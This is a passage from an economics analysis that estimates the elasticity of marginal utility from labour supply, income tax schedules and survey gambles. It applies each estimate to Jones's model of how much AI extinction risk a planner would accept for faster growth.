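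With this formula it is possible to work out how each parameter affects the tolerable risk of extinction. Let L be the planner's loss if everyone dies and G the gain if AI succeeds, both measured as yearly averages in the units of Jones's model. If we keep fixed what she would pay to avoid a tiny risk of extinction, the tolerable risk is

δ* = X / (L + X), where X = (1 − e^(−kG)) / k

When k is close to zero, X is close to G and the result is close to Jones's. When k is large, X can't exceed 1/k, however large the gain. The curvature of u(c) therefore determines the value of richer years relative to being alive, and k determines how much of that gain counts when the planner has to take a risk to get it.

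With 10 per cent growth, L is 7 and G is 4 if 1/ψ is 1, but L is 6.5 and G is only 0.33 if 1/ψ is 2. The table gives the tolerable risk for different combinations. Risk aversion here means aversion to gambles over lifetime consumption at today's level, and it equals 1/ψ plus k. For simplicity, the calculation treats Jones's 2 per cent rate purely as discounting. The last column comes from Jones's own equation, which uses the same number for risk aversion and 1/ψ.

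| Risk aversion | δ* if 1/ψ = 1 | δ* if 1/ψ = 2 | δ* if 1/ψ = 3 | δ* in Jones's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | – | – | 36% |
| 2 | 12% | 4.9% | – | 4.9% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 3.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 0.14% |

This shows why values from finance don't belong in Jones's formula. A γ of 10 gives such a low tolerable risk in that formula because it assumes that people who are very averse to risk also get almost nothing from being richer. The finance literature combines a γ of 10 with a ψ of 1.5, which implies the opposite. When risk aversion has its own parameter, a value of 10 gives a tolerable risk of 1.3 to 1.8 per cent, roughly ten times higher than in Jones's formula.

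Risk aversion matters most when utility is close to logarithmic. Raising it from 1 to 2 with ψ at 1 cuts the tolerable risk from 36 to 12 per cent. It also caps the tolerable risk at 12.5 per cent, however much consumption grows, whereas log utility has no such cap. If ψ is one-third, as Havranek's corrected estimates suggest, risk aversion hardly matters because the gain is already small. The tolerable risk is then between 1.3 and 1.9 per cent for any risk aversion from 3 to 10.

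The separate risk-aversion parameter matters much more if AI also lengthens lives. In Jones's model, halving the death rate raises the tolerable risk to at least 25 per cent, whatever γ is. If 1/ψ is 2 and the planner applies the risk-sensitive formula to total welfare, the tolerable risk is 29 per cent with no extra risk aversion. It falls to 12.5 per cent if risk aversion is 3, 4.9 per cent if it is 5 and 1.9 per cent if it is 10, because a planner who dislikes gambles over the length of life is less willing to risk the years people already have for the chance of more. This calculation is rough, since it applies risk aversion to the fate of humanity as a whole but not to each person's ordinary risk of dying. It still shows that the 25 per cent floor depends on an assumption about risk that Jones can't relax with a single γ.

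No published model that weighs AI growth against extinction risk seems to use Epstein–Zin or risk-sensitive preferences, although economists have applied them to climate change. Such a model would need three numbers instead of Jones's two. Wages in dangerous jobs provide evidence about the value of a year of life, and savings data provide evidence about ψ. The evidence about k comes mostly from financial gambles, in which people risk money but not their lives.

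## Labour supply and Chetty's upper bound

If extra money quickly lost its value as people got richer, a big pay rise would make them work much less. A nurse whose hourly pay doubled could earn her old income in half the time, and if she had little use for more money, she would take most of the gain as free time. Wages in rich countries have risen several-fold over the past century, but working hours have fallen only slowly. Chetty's *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities* (2006) uses evidence on how working hours respond to pay to estimate γ without relying on share prices or savings. Its central estimate is 1 and its upper bound is 2, far below the values that seem necessary to explain share returns.

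### How working hours reveal γ

Suppose a worker earns w for each hour and works l hours. She also has unearned income y, such as interest or rent, so her consumption is c = y + wl. An extra hour brings her w dollars, each worth u′(c), and costs her an hour of free time. She works until

w × u′(c) = the cost to her of one more hour

In the simplest case, that cost depends on how long she works and not on how much she consumes.

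A 1 per cent rise in hourly pay encourages a worker to work longer because each hour earns her more (the substitution effect). It also makes her richer, so each dollar is worth less to her, which encourages her to work less (the income effect). If she has no unearned income, her consumption at her current hours rises by 1 per cent and u′(c) falls by γ per cent, so the value to her of an hour's pay changes by 1 − γ per cent. She therefore works more if γ is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same hours if it is exactly 1.

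To put a number on γ, Chetty compares two responses that labour economists measure:

- The income elasticity, ε_y, is the percentage change in hours when unearned income rises by 1 per cent. It is normally negative.
- The compensated wage elasticity, ε_w, is the percentage change in hours when the wage rises by 1 per cent and unearned income falls by just enough to leave the worker no better off. It measures the substitution effect alone, and is positive.

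A 1 per cent rise in the reward for work therefore changes hours by ε_w per cent. A 1 per cent rise in unearned income raises consumption by y/c per cent, which lowers the reward for work by γ × y/c per cent. Hours then change by −γ × (y/c) × ε_w per cent, which must equal ε_y. Rearranging gives

γ = −(c/y) × ε_y / ε_w

For example, Thomas MaCurdy's 1981 study of American married men found an income elasticity of −0.02 and a compensated wage elasticity of 0.13. Chetty assumes that unearned income is half of earnings, roughly the ratio of capital income to labour income in the United States, which makes c/y equal to 3. So γ is 3 × 0.02/0.13, or 0.46.

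Economists disagree about how much people respond to wages, but the formula uses only the ratio of the two elasticities. A study that finds small responses to both wages and income can therefore imply the same γ as one that finds large responses to both.

### The estimates

Chetty applied the formula to 33 sets of estimates. They cover groups such as British women affected by tax reforms, older American men whose pensions shrank if they earned too much, and poor couples who received tax credits. Some measure hours worked, and others measure employment or earnings. Three sets rely on long-run trends or comparisons between countries.

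The mean γ was 0.71, and the values ranged from 0.15 to 1.78, with only three above 1.25. The mean gives a lot of weight to one survey of studies of men, which accounts for 20 of the 33 estimates and is included as an average of 0.63. Counting that survey as one estimate raises the mean to 0.82.

In Jones's equation, a γ of 0.71 would justify accepting any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for 10 per cent growth. But the simple formula probably underestimates γ, because it leaves out one reason why people with a high γ might keep working.

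### Spending more because of work

People may get more out of money when they work long hours, because they buy meals out and pay for travel, or because spending makes a hard job more bearable. Economists call this complementarity between consumption and work. If it is strong, a worker with a high γ might not cut her hours when her pay rises, and the simple formula would understate γ.

Choices about hours aren't enough to measure this effect, because utility functions with very different values of γ can lead to the same choices. Chetty therefore looked at people who stopped working involuntarily. Someone with full insurance would arrange her spending so that an extra dollar was worth the same in and out of work. If she still spent less after losing her job, it would be because work makes spending more valuable. Most people lack full insurance and also cut back because they are short of money,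 so the fall in their spending overstates the effect and gives an upper limit.

The studies Chetty cites find that consumption falls by less than 10 per cent after a job loss, and not at all among people who had savings. Food consumption falls by about 11 per cent after a long-term disability, and spending falls by less than 15 per cent at retirement. Chetty took 15 per cent as the limit, so the simple estimate has to be divided by 1 − (c/wl) × 0.15. When unearned income is half of earnings, this divisor is 0.775, which raises γ by 29 per cent.

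| Type of evidence | Number of estimates | Mean γ, no complementarity | Mean γ, strongest plausible complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 26 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Whether people work | 2 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Total earnings | 2 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Long-run trends and country comparisons | 3 | 1.37 | 1.95 |
| All | 33 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

Chetty's central estimate of 1 comes from the overall mean of 0.97. With that estimate, Jones's equation gives a tolerable risk of 41 per cent.

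To find an upper bound, Chetty asked how strong the income effect would have to be for γ to be high. Suppose a permanent pay rise leaves hours unchanged because the income and substitution effects cancel out. If unearned income is half of earnings, γ is then 1.5 without complementarity and 1.94 with the strongest complementarity he allows. In a survey of 134 labour and public economists, the large majority thought that higher pay either leaves hours unchanged or raises them. If they are right, γ is at most 1.5 in the first case and 1.94 in the second.

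The long-run trend suggests a stronger income effect. Hours worked in the United States fell by 25 per cent in the twentieth century while wages rose eightfold. Chetty inferred that the income effect is at most a third larger than the substitution effect, which gives an upper bound on γ of 2.0, or 2.57 with the strongest complementarity. The bound of 2 is therefore not strict, and two of his long-run estimates reach 2.25 and 2.30 after adjusting for complementarity.

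Chetty's calculation from the trend also contains an error. He divided a 25 per cent fall in hours by a 700 per cent rise in wages to get an elasticity of −0.035, then doubled it to −0.07 in case work has become less tiring. Dividing percentages doesn't work for changes this large. With an elasticity of −0.07, an eightfold rise in wages would reduce hours by only 14 per cent, and a 25 per cent fall needs an elasticity of about −0.14. Using −0.14 in his formula raises the bound from 2 to 2.5, or to 3.3 with the strongest complementarity. But he also assumed that unearned income stayed the same while wages rose eightfold. Income from capital grew too, and correcting for this would lower γ.

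Even a bound of 3.3 conflicts with explanations of the equity premium that rely on a high γ. Chetty concluded that strong risk aversion must come from something other than the falling marginal utility of money. He notes that the bound also applies to Epstein–Zin preferences when a gamble is settled immediately. If so, it also limits k, the separate aversion to gambles.

### Frictions and windfalls

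Many workers can't choose their hours freely, and many ignore small changes in their take-home pay. Such frictions could hide people's real preferences. Chetty argued in 2006 that they shrink both the income response and the wage response and so leave the ratio between them unchanged, but this holds only if both shrink in the same proportion. Chetty (2009) calculated in *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions* that ignoring the tax changes used to measure wage responses typically costs workers less than 1 per cent of their earnings. A lottery prize is much harder to ignore, so frictions may mainly hide the response to wages. If they do, the measured ratio is too high and the true γ is lower than the estimates.

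The size of the income effect is more controversial. Lotteries are a good way to measure it because luck decides who gets the money. Chetty used Imbens and Rubin's Massachusetts study, *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption*, which compared winners of large prizes with winners of small ones. Later studies, which use larger samples or official records, disagree with each other. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2015) found in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* that Swedish winners earn about 11 cents less over their lives for each extra dollar. Another version of the paper puts the figure at 17 cents for someone who wins at 20 and 4 cents for someone who wins at 60.

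The American response is much larger. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) estimate in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* that an extra dollar of unearned income reduces a household's earnings by about 50 cents. Its taxes fall by 10 cents, so it gives up 40 cents of take-home pay and consumes 60 cents more. Mankiw's blog post *Income effects on labor supply* (2021) highlighted the paper's conclusion that a universal basic income would have a large effect on earnings. This prediction is based on the behaviour of lottery winners, who may differ from the people who would receive such payments.

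The formula can also be stated in dollars, with γ equal to c/wl times the take-home pay given up per extra dollar, divided by ε_w. Chetty's 2009 paper puts ε_w at 0.33 for the hours of people in work, after allowing for frictions. With unearned income still at half of earnings, the American response then implies a γ of 1.8 and the Swedish response a γ of 0.5. Including people's decisions about whether to work at all adds 0.25 to ε_w and lowers the American figure to 1.0.

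But ε_w may be smaller. *Intertemporal Substitution in Labor Supply* (Elminejad, Havranek and colleagues, 2024) combines more than 1,400 estimates of the Frisch elasticity, which is never smaller than ε_w. It measures how hours respond to a wage change that leaves the value of a dollar unchanged, such as a temporary raise. The published estimates average 0.5, but the paper's best estimate is about 0.25 after correcting for publication bias and weaker research designs. If the Frisch elasticity is 0.25 and the American income effect is right, ε_w is 0.15 and γ is 4. With the Swedish income effect, γ is 0.7. Elminejad and colleagues warn that they can't separate preferences from frictions and inattention, so people's underlying willingness to shift their hours may be greater than 0.25 suggests.

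Heathcote, Storesletten and Violante (2014), in *Consumption and Labor Supply with Partial Insurance*, estimated both responses together, using the wages, hours and consumption of American households from 1967 to 2006. Their model separates wage changes that households are insured against, for example through a partner's earnings, from those they are not. An insured rise in wages encourages work without making the household richer, while an uninsured rise also makes it richer, so we can find the income effect by comparing the two. The estimate of γ was 1.71 with a standard error of 0.05, and variants of the model that dropped one assumption or one source of data gave 1.5 to 2.1.

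In this model people are less averse to gambles over wealth than γ suggests, because someone who loses money can work more. Heathcote and colleagues' formula for this, with their estimates, gives a relative risk aversion of 0.96, close to that of log utility. But this doesn't remove the ceiling on utility, because a person who becomes many times richer will eventually stop working and can't cut her hours any further.

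### Commitments and small gambles

Chetty suggests that one reason people seem so afraid of small losses, even if γ is only 1 or 2, may be consumption commitments, such as rent or car payments, which are expensive to change. If someone with log utility (γ = 1) spends half her income on rent and her income falls by 10 per cent, she has to cut everything else by 20 per cent to stay in the same flat. She therefore treats small gambles as if her γ were 2. If commitments took up 80 per cent of her income, she would behave as if her γ were 5.

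The arithmetic is the same as for habits, but commitments don't last. If her income fell by half, she would move to a cheaper flat and spread the loss over all her spending, and if it rose fifty-fold, she would move to a better one. Her underlying γ of 1 therefore applies to large and permanent changes.

Matthew Rabin has shown that, without some extra mechanism of this kind, expected utility can explain reasonable caution about moderate losses only by implying absurd caution about large ones. An estimate of γ from small gambles may therefore mostly reflect the effects of rent and habits, which would matter much less in a choice about AI.

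### A century of falling hours

Working hours are the longest record of how people respond to large gains in income. Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, found that hours per person have fallen by 0.3 to 0.5 per cent a year across developed countries for more than a century. At that rate they halve in about 175 years. Hours per adult have hardly changed in the United States since 1950, but only because more people, especially women, took jobs while hours per worker kept falling.

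These numbers are enough to estimate γ if we also know the Frisch elasticity. Suppose output per hour and wages grow by 2 per cent a year and hours fall by 0.4 per cent, so that consumption grows by 1.6 per cent. The reward for an hour's work then changes by 2 − 1.6γ per cent. Meanwhile the cost of the last hour falls, because a person who works less is less tired. If the Frisch elasticity is θ, it falls by 0.4/θ per cent. The two have to change at the same rate, so

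2 − 1.6γ = −0.4/θ

With a Frisch elasticity of 0.5, the right side is −0.8 and γ is 1.75. The table gives other cases, with the tolerable extinction risk from Jones's equation for an AI whose only benefit is 10 per cent growth.

| Frisch elasticity | γ | Tolerable extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.25 | 17% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 4% |

Hours can fall steadily as wages rise only if γ is above 1, whatever the Frisch elasticity. Utility therefore has a ceiling if this pattern continues for ever. If hours were constant, as in the post-war American figures, γ would be exactly 1 and the tolerable risk would be 36 per cent. The estimate of γ also depends on how fast hours fall. With a Frisch elasticity of 0.25, γ is 1.9 if hours fall by 0.3 per cent a year and 2.7 if they fall by 0.5 per cent.

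The same formula rules out very high values of γ. If γ were 10 and the Frisch elasticity 0.25, hours would have fallen by about 1.3 per cent a year, and a 60-hour week in 1870 would have shrunk to about 11 hours by 2000. The γ of 4 from the American lottery study would imply a fall of 0.75 per cent a year, about twice the actual rate.

For a decision about AI, this evidence has a clear advantage over small gambles. Gambles in surveys and financial markets usually change consumption by a few per cent, or at most double it, whereas wages rose eightfold in the twentieth century. Over a century people change their homes and habits, and employers and governments change the length of the working week, so frictions and commitments matter much less. New products such as cars and antibiotics gave people more reasons to want money as they got richer, and AI would probably bring new products too.

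But hours may have fallen for reasons other than income. Pensions and higher taxes discourage work, and television and cheap travel have made free time more enjoyable. If these caused part of the decline, γ is lower than the table suggests. If jobs have become more pleasant, hours would otherwise have fallen further, and γ is higher. Boppart and Krusell think preferences are the best explanation for such a steady trend across so many countries, because over a long period institutions must respond to what people want. But they also describe utility functions whose curvature isn't constant, and we can't infer from hours worked how people would value consumption fifty times higher than today's.

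In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that his generation's grandchildren would work 15 hours a week. His date was far too early, but if hours kept falling with income as they have since 1870, a fifty-fold rise in consumption would shorten a 40-hour week to 15 hours.

Jones's model ignores this extra free time, so it slightly understates the gain from AI. With a γ of 1.75, a Frisch elasticity of 0.5 and earnings equal to two-thirds of consumption, never having to work again would be worth about a fifth of a year's consumption each year. Extra consumption could add at most 1.33 years' worth. Free time would therefore raise the largest possible gain by about a sixth, too little to change the tolerable risk much.

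## Income tax schedules and equal sacrifice

Chetty inferred γ from how workers respond to a pay rise. Other economists infer it from income tax rates. Most governments take a larger share of income from high earners, and one justification is that a rich person feels the loss of a dollar less than a poor person does. If governments set taxes on this principle, economists can calculate γ from the tax rates. Most estimates lie between 1 and 2, with about 1.5 for Britain.

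### From tax rates to γ

John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that equal taxation "means equality of sacrifice". Economists usually take this to mean that everyone should give up the same amount of utility. If a person earns Y and pays T in tax, then

u(Y) − u(Y − T) = k

where k is the same at every income. Now compare her with someone who earns one dollar more. Before tax, the extra dollar is worth u′(Y). After tax, the second person keeps only 1 − m of it, where m is the marginal tax rate, but each cent is worth more because tax has made them both poorer. The two sacrifices are equal only if

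u′(Y) = (1 − m) × u′(Y − T)

With the CRRA formula, u′(c) is c^(−γ). Writing a for the average tax rate, T/Y, the condition becomes 1 − m = (1 − a)^γ, and so

γ = ln(1 − m) / ln(1 − a)

For example, if someone pays 25 per cent of her income in tax and would pay 35 per cent of her next dollar, γ is ln 0.65 / ln 0.75, or about 1.5.

The next table reverses the calculation and shows what share of income people would pay if everyone gave up as much utility as an average earner who pays 20 per cent.

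| γ | Average income | Twice the average | Ten times the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 14% | 7% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 27% | 47% |
| 2 | 20% | 33% | 71% |
| 3 | 20% | 45% | 87% |

Marginal utility falls in every row, but the tax is progressive only if γ is above 1. With log utility (γ = 1), losing a fifth of one's income reduces utility by the same amount at any income, so everyone pays the same rate. The formula therefore gives a γ above 1 for any progressive tax, whatever people's preferences are. A tax-based estimate of 1.5 is no evidence against a γ of 0.7, because the method would produce 0.7 only if the rich paid a smaller share of their income than the poor.

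High values of γ also imply tax schedules that no government uses. If γ is 2, even an infinitely rich person would have to give up as much utility as the average earner, which would leave her with only four times average income.

Young (1986), in *Progressive Taxation and the Equal Sacrifice Principle*, showed that utility must be a CRRA function with a γ of 1 or more if the tax system meets four conditions. Taxes must impose equal sacrifice on everyone, never be negative, never take a smaller share of income from the rich than from the poor, and keep the same distribution of the burden when all incomes and the total tax rise in the same proportion.

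### The estimates

Young reported that schedules of this type closely fit the American and West German tax systems of the time, with estimates that imply a γ of 1.65 to 1.75. In a longer study, *Progressive Taxation and Equal Sacrifice*, Young (1990) examined American schedules from 1957 to 1987. He found that equal sacrifice explained the distribution of the tax burden quite well in most years, even though the top rate fell from 91 to 38.5 per cent. The main exception was the schedule that followed the 1986 tax reform, where he suggested that legislators had cared more about having fewer tax brackets than about equal sacrifice.

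*The elasticity of marginal utility of consumption* (Evans, 2005) applied the method to 20 developed countries. Its estimates averaged about 1.4 and ranged from 1 in Ireland to 1.79 in Austria.

Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, used 134 earnings bands from nine British tax years between 2000 and 2010, the highest at £1.94 million a year. They calculated the average and marginal tax rates for a single person in each band, including National Insurance, a payroll contribution that works much like an income tax, and then found the γ that best fitted all the bands. Weighting each band by its number of taxpayers gave a γ of 1.52, with a standard error of 0.05, and weighting all bands equally gave 1.27. Leaving out National Insurance raised these estimates to 1.63 and 1.30.

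They also calculated γ for a worker on the average production wage in each year from 1948 to 2007. It fell sharply after the Second World War, as the gap between her marginal and average tax rates narrowed, and settled at a lower level. Over the whole period γ averaged 1.45, with a 95 per cent range of 1.38 to 1.51. When they allowed for tax policy persisting from year to year, the long-run average was 1.57, with a 95 per cent range of 1.09 to 2.07.

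The last column of this table applies Jones's equation to an AI whose only benefit is to raise growth from 2 to 10 per cent.

| Study | Tax schedules | γ | Tolerable extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | United States and West Germany, 1980s | 1.65–1.75 | 7–8% |
| Evans | 20 developed countries, average | 1.4 | 12% |
| Evans | Ireland (lowest) | 1 | 36% |
| Evans | Austria (highest) | 1.79 | 6% |
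| Groom and Maddison | Britain, 2000–2010, weighted | 1.52 | 10% |
| Groom and Maddison | Britain, 2000–2010, unweighted | 1.27 | 16% |
| Groom and Maddison | Britain, average wage, 1948–2007 | 1.45 | 11% |

Evans later got a lower figure for Britain. In *The marginal social valuation of income for the UK* (2008), he combined modified tax estimates with evidence from foreign aid and from a proposal to link fines to income, and concluded that γ was close to 1.

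### Why one schedule gives many values

Real tax systems have a few brackets, each with a fixed rate, whereas equal sacrifice requires a marginal rate that changes smoothly with income. The estimate of γ therefore varies with income, even within a single schedule. For example, an imaginary country might take nothing from the first £10,000 of income, 30 per cent of income between £10,000 and £50,000, and 40 per cent of anything above that.

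| Income | Average rate | Marginal rate | γ from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| £12,000 | 5% | 30% | 7.0 |
| £20,000 | 15% | 30% | 2.2 |
| £30,000 | 20% | 30% | 1.6 |
| £49,000 | 24% | 30% | 1.3 |
| £51,000 | 24% | 40% | 1.8 |
| £100,000 | 32% | 40% | 1.3 |
| £1,000,000 | 39% | 40% | 1.03 |

People's attitudes to money don't change much between incomes of £49,000 and £51,000. Because the top bracket has no upper limit, the average tax rate approaches the top rate at very high incomes, and γ approaches 1. This is probably why Groom and Maddison's estimate fell when they gave a band with a few very rich people as much weight as one with millions of ordinary earners. Their standard error is small, but it measures how closely the bands fit a single γ, not whether equal sacrifice is the right assumption.

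A government's need for money can also change the estimate. If the government reduced the tax-free allowance, so that the person in the first example paid 28 per cent of her income instead of 25 and still faced a marginal rate of 35 per cent, the γ estimated from her taxes would fall from 1.5 to 1.3. Britain's falling post-war estimates may reflect such decisions, since it seems unlikely that the British came to value extra money so differently within a few years.

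Income tax is also only part of what governments do about inequality. They pay benefits to many poor people, who gain utility instead of sacrificing it, and Young had to exclude these payments to get his result. Income tax schedules also leave out taxes on spending, which often take a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich.

### Whether sacrifice is equal

A government could instead ask everyone to give up the same percentage of their utility. A. J. Cohen Stuart proposed this in 1889, with a logarithmic utility function that equals zero at a subsistence income. Suppose everyone gives up 13.3 per cent of that utility. Someone who earns about 8.7 times the subsistence income then pays an average rate of 25 per cent and a marginal rate of 35 per cent. The same rates gave a γ of 1.5 under equal sacrifice, but here γ is 1.

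Young objected that Cohen Stuart's scheme depends on the exact level of subsistence. More generally, a percentage of utility depends on where utility is set to zero, and so on the constant ū, which cancels out under equal sacrifice.

Tax data alone cannot settle which rule governments follow because, as Groom and Maddison point out, any test of equal sacrifice has to assume a utility function first. Weinzierl (2012), in *The Promise of Positive Optimal Taxation*, instead asked Americans to choose between two tax policies for a country with the US income distribution. One followed equal sacrifice, and the other maximized total utility, which usually means taking much more from the rich. Nearly 60 per cent preferred equal sacrifice. When he offered a wider range of policies, nearly half chose a mixture of the two principles.

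Some people may have chosen equal sacrifice only because it redistributes less, and the respondents were not a random sample of Americans. Weinzierl found some further support for equal sacrifice in how governments avoid taxing personal characteristics. A government that wanted only to maximize total utility would tax tall people more, because they earn more on average and can't become shorter to avoid the tax. Almost nobody wants this, and it would violate equal sacrifice, under which tax should depend only on a person's ability to earn. In his simulations, combining equal sacrifice with maximizing total utility reproduced governments' avoidance of such taxes and gave tax rates close to the actual ones.

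If voters want a mixture, the simple formula probably overstates γ, because it attributes all of the tax's progressivity to equal sacrifice. Concern about work incentives has the opposite effect, because a government that would like to tax the rich more but fears that they would work less chooses a flatter schedule, which lowers the estimate of γ.

### Schedules as a compromise with incentives

Economists can take incentives into account by assuming that the government has already chosen the best tax schedule, given how people respond to tax. They then work out how much the government must value an extra pound for people at each income, which they call a welfare weight. Weinzierl cites several studies that use this inverse-optimum approach, including one by François Bourguignon and Amedeo Spadaro.

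Suppose the average person in the imaginary country's top bracket earns £100,000, and the government raises the top rate from 40 to 41 per cent. If her earnings didn't change, she would pay £500 more. But she now keeps 59 pence of each extra pound instead of 60, a fall of 1.7 per cent. If her earnings fall by a quarter of that percentage, she earns about £417 less and the government loses £167 in tax, so it gains only £333. She is still about £500 worse off, because the time she gets back is worth about as much to her as the take-home pay she gives up. If 40 per cent was already the best rate, the government must value £500 for her as much as £333 of revenue, which makes her welfare weight 333/500, or 0.67.

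Getting γ from this requires an assumption, here that the government values its own money as highly as money in the hands of someone who earns £30,000. That person keeps £24,000 after tax, and the top earner keeps £68,000, about 2.8 times as much. A γ of 0.4 makes the top earner's pound worth 67 pence. The table shows how γ changes with the response to tax, which is the percentage by which earnings fall when the share people keep falls by 1 per cent.

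| Response of earnings | Welfare weight of top earners | γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.07 | 2.6 |

For the same two people, the equal-sacrifice formula gives 1.6 and 1.3. The results differ because the equal-sacrifice method assumes the 40 per cent rate makes the top earner's loss equal to everyone else's, while the inverse-optimum method assumes the government stops at 40 per cent because further revenue is not worth the harm to her. If she barely responds to tax, the government could take more from her, so stopping there implies that it values her pounds almost as much as anyone's. If she responds strongly, the last increase raised little revenue, and the government would have made it only if it cared little about her loss. If her response is above 0.75, a lower top rate would raise more money, and no γ could justify the schedule.

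This method can give a γ below 1, but the estimate depends on how strongly people respond to tax, which economists still dispute. The method also assumes that every feature of the schedule is deliberate. If rich people lobbied for a lower top rate, the calculation would wrongly treat that rate as evidence of concern for their welfare.

### What tax schedules can say about AI

Jones's planner makes one choice for everybody, and a tax schedule is one of the few large choices that societies make this way. Frank Cowell and Karen Gardiner argued in 1999 that tax-based estimates should be taken seriously because politicians have to defend tax policy to voters. Tax schedules also involve large sums of real money and cover people whose incomes differ by a factor of 50 or more. People may vote for policies that their own spending would not predict, and governments already use tax-based estimates when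 they weigh the costs and benefits of public projects.

However, ū cancels out of the equal-sacrifice equation, so a tax schedule can't be used to estimate the value of being alive. A society's dislike of inequality also need not match how much its members want to be richer. For example, a voter may support high taxes on the rich because she thinks great wealth corrupts politics. The γ inferred from her vote will be high, but she might still benefit a lot from being ten times richer, and accept more risk for it than that γ implies.

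Tax estimates are more useful for weighing gains to different people. In Jones's model everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, but the owners of AI companies might receive much of the extra income. With a γ of 1.5, an extra $1,000 for someone who consumes ten times the average is worth about as much as $32 for an average person. If most of the gains from AI went to people that rich, the planner would accept a much smaller risk of extinction than Jones's equation gives.

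## Surveys of gambles and of life satisfaction

Researchers can estimate γ by asking people how large a cut in income they would risk for a chance of doubling it, or by asking rich and poor people how satisfied they are with their lives. Americans' answers about gambles imply a typical γ of about 6. In Jones's equation, that value would justify an extinction risk of 0.4 per cent for an AI whose only benefit is 10 per cent growth. Ratings of life satisfaction imply a γ of about 1.3, which would justify a risk of 17 per cent.

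### Gambling with a lifetime's income

The best-known gamble question comes from Robert Barsky, Thomas Juster, Miles Kimball and Matthew Shapiro, who published their results in 1997. They wrote it for the Health and Retirement Study, which began in 1992 with Americans aged 51 to 61 and their spouses. Respondents imagine that they have a good job that guarantees their present family income for life. They can swap it for an equally good job that is equally likely to double that income or cut it by a third. If they accept, the interviewer asks again with a cut of a half, and if they refuse, with a cut of a fifth. Later rounds added cuts of a tenth and three-quarters.

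Someone is indifferent between her current job and the new one when doubling her income would add as much utility as the cut would take away. If γ is 1, utility is the logarithm of income, and halving income loses as much utility as doubling it gains, so a person just willing to risk half her income has a γ of 1. If γ is 2, utility is ū − 1/c. Doubling an income of 1 raises utility from ū − 1 to ū − 0.5, and losing a third lowers it to ū − 1.5, so a person just willing to risk a third has a γ of 2. By the same condition, γ is 0.31 for someone just willing to risk three-quarters of her income, 3.8 for a fifth and 7.5 for a tenth.

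| Largest cut accepted | γ | Share of answers, 2002 | Tolerable extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused even a tenth | Above 7.5 | 44.8% | Below 0.3% |
| A tenth | 3.8–7.5 | 18.6% | 0.3–1.1% |
| A fifth | 2–3.8 | 15.3% | 1.1–4.9% |
| A third | 1–2 | 9.6% | 4.9–36% |
| A half | 0.31–1 | 6.1% | 36% or more |
| Three-quarters | Below 0.31 | 5.6% | Any risk short of certainty |

The results were similar in the much larger 1992 round. Of more than 11,000 people, 65 per cent refused to risk a fifth of their income and 13 per cent were willing to risk half.

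Individual answers are unreliable, though. In *Imputing Risk Tolerance From Survey Responses*, Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro (2008) found that almost half of the 693 people who heard the same question in 1992 and 1994 gave an answer in a different category the second time. They assume that true attitudes to risk never change, so they treat whatever persists in a person's answers as preference and most of the rest as error. On this assumption, people's answers vary much more because of error than because of real differences in attitude.

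Random errors in survey answers make some cautious people look like gamblers and some moderately cautious people look extremely cautious, which puts too many people at both ends of the distribution. Correcting for these errors lowered average risk tolerance (1/γ) from 0.65 to 0.21 and average γ from about 34 to 8.2. The median γ changed much less, from about 7.2 to 6.3, so it is the safer number to use.

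After the correction, a quarter of people have a γ below 3.9 and a quarter have one above 10.3. Fewer than one in a hundred have a γ of 1 or less, although 12 per cent of the answers in 2002 fell in that range. The correction relies on the assumption that the logarithm of risk tolerance follows a bell curve. It also treats real changes in risk tolerance, such as becoming more cautious after losing a job, as mistakes in one of the interviews. The wording of the question seems to cause a smaller bias. Some people may refuse the new job only because they prefer what they already have, so from 1998 interviewers described someone who has to move because of allergies and must choose between two new jobs. Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro estimate that the original wording lowered measured risk tolerance by 11 per cent.

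The answers predict some real behaviour. The household of someone at the 75th percentile of risk tolerance holds about 2.6 percentage points more of its financial wealth in shares than the household of someone at the 25th percentile. The average is 16 per cent. But in standard theory the proportion held in shares rises in line with risk tolerance, so the more tolerant person's should be nearly three times as large. Either the answers are a poor measure of what guides investors, or investors do not follow the theory.

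### Rabin's argument about small bets

The gambles in the Health and Retirement Study involve a large part of a person's lifetime income. People also refuse bets over a few dollars, and Rabin argued in 2000 that the falling marginal utility of money cannot explain why.

Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11, however rich she was. The $11 must be worth no more to her than the $10, so the last dollar she would gain is worth at most 10/11 of the first dollar she would lose. Those two dollars are about $21 apart. She would also refuse the bet if she were $21 richer, so the value of a dollar must fall by at least another eleventh over the next $21, and so on. Once she is $1,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth at most about 1 per cent of what it was worth at the start. Rabin showed that she would have to refuse any bet with an even chance of losing $100, no matter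 how much she could win. Under the CRRA formula, a person who consumes $40,000 would need a γ of about 360 to refuse the original bet.

Rabin's argument works even if a person refuses the small bet only over a limited range of wealth, which answers some economists' objection that no sensible person would refuse it at every level of wealth. Someone who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 whenever she has less than $300,000 would also refuse, when she has $290,000, an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million.

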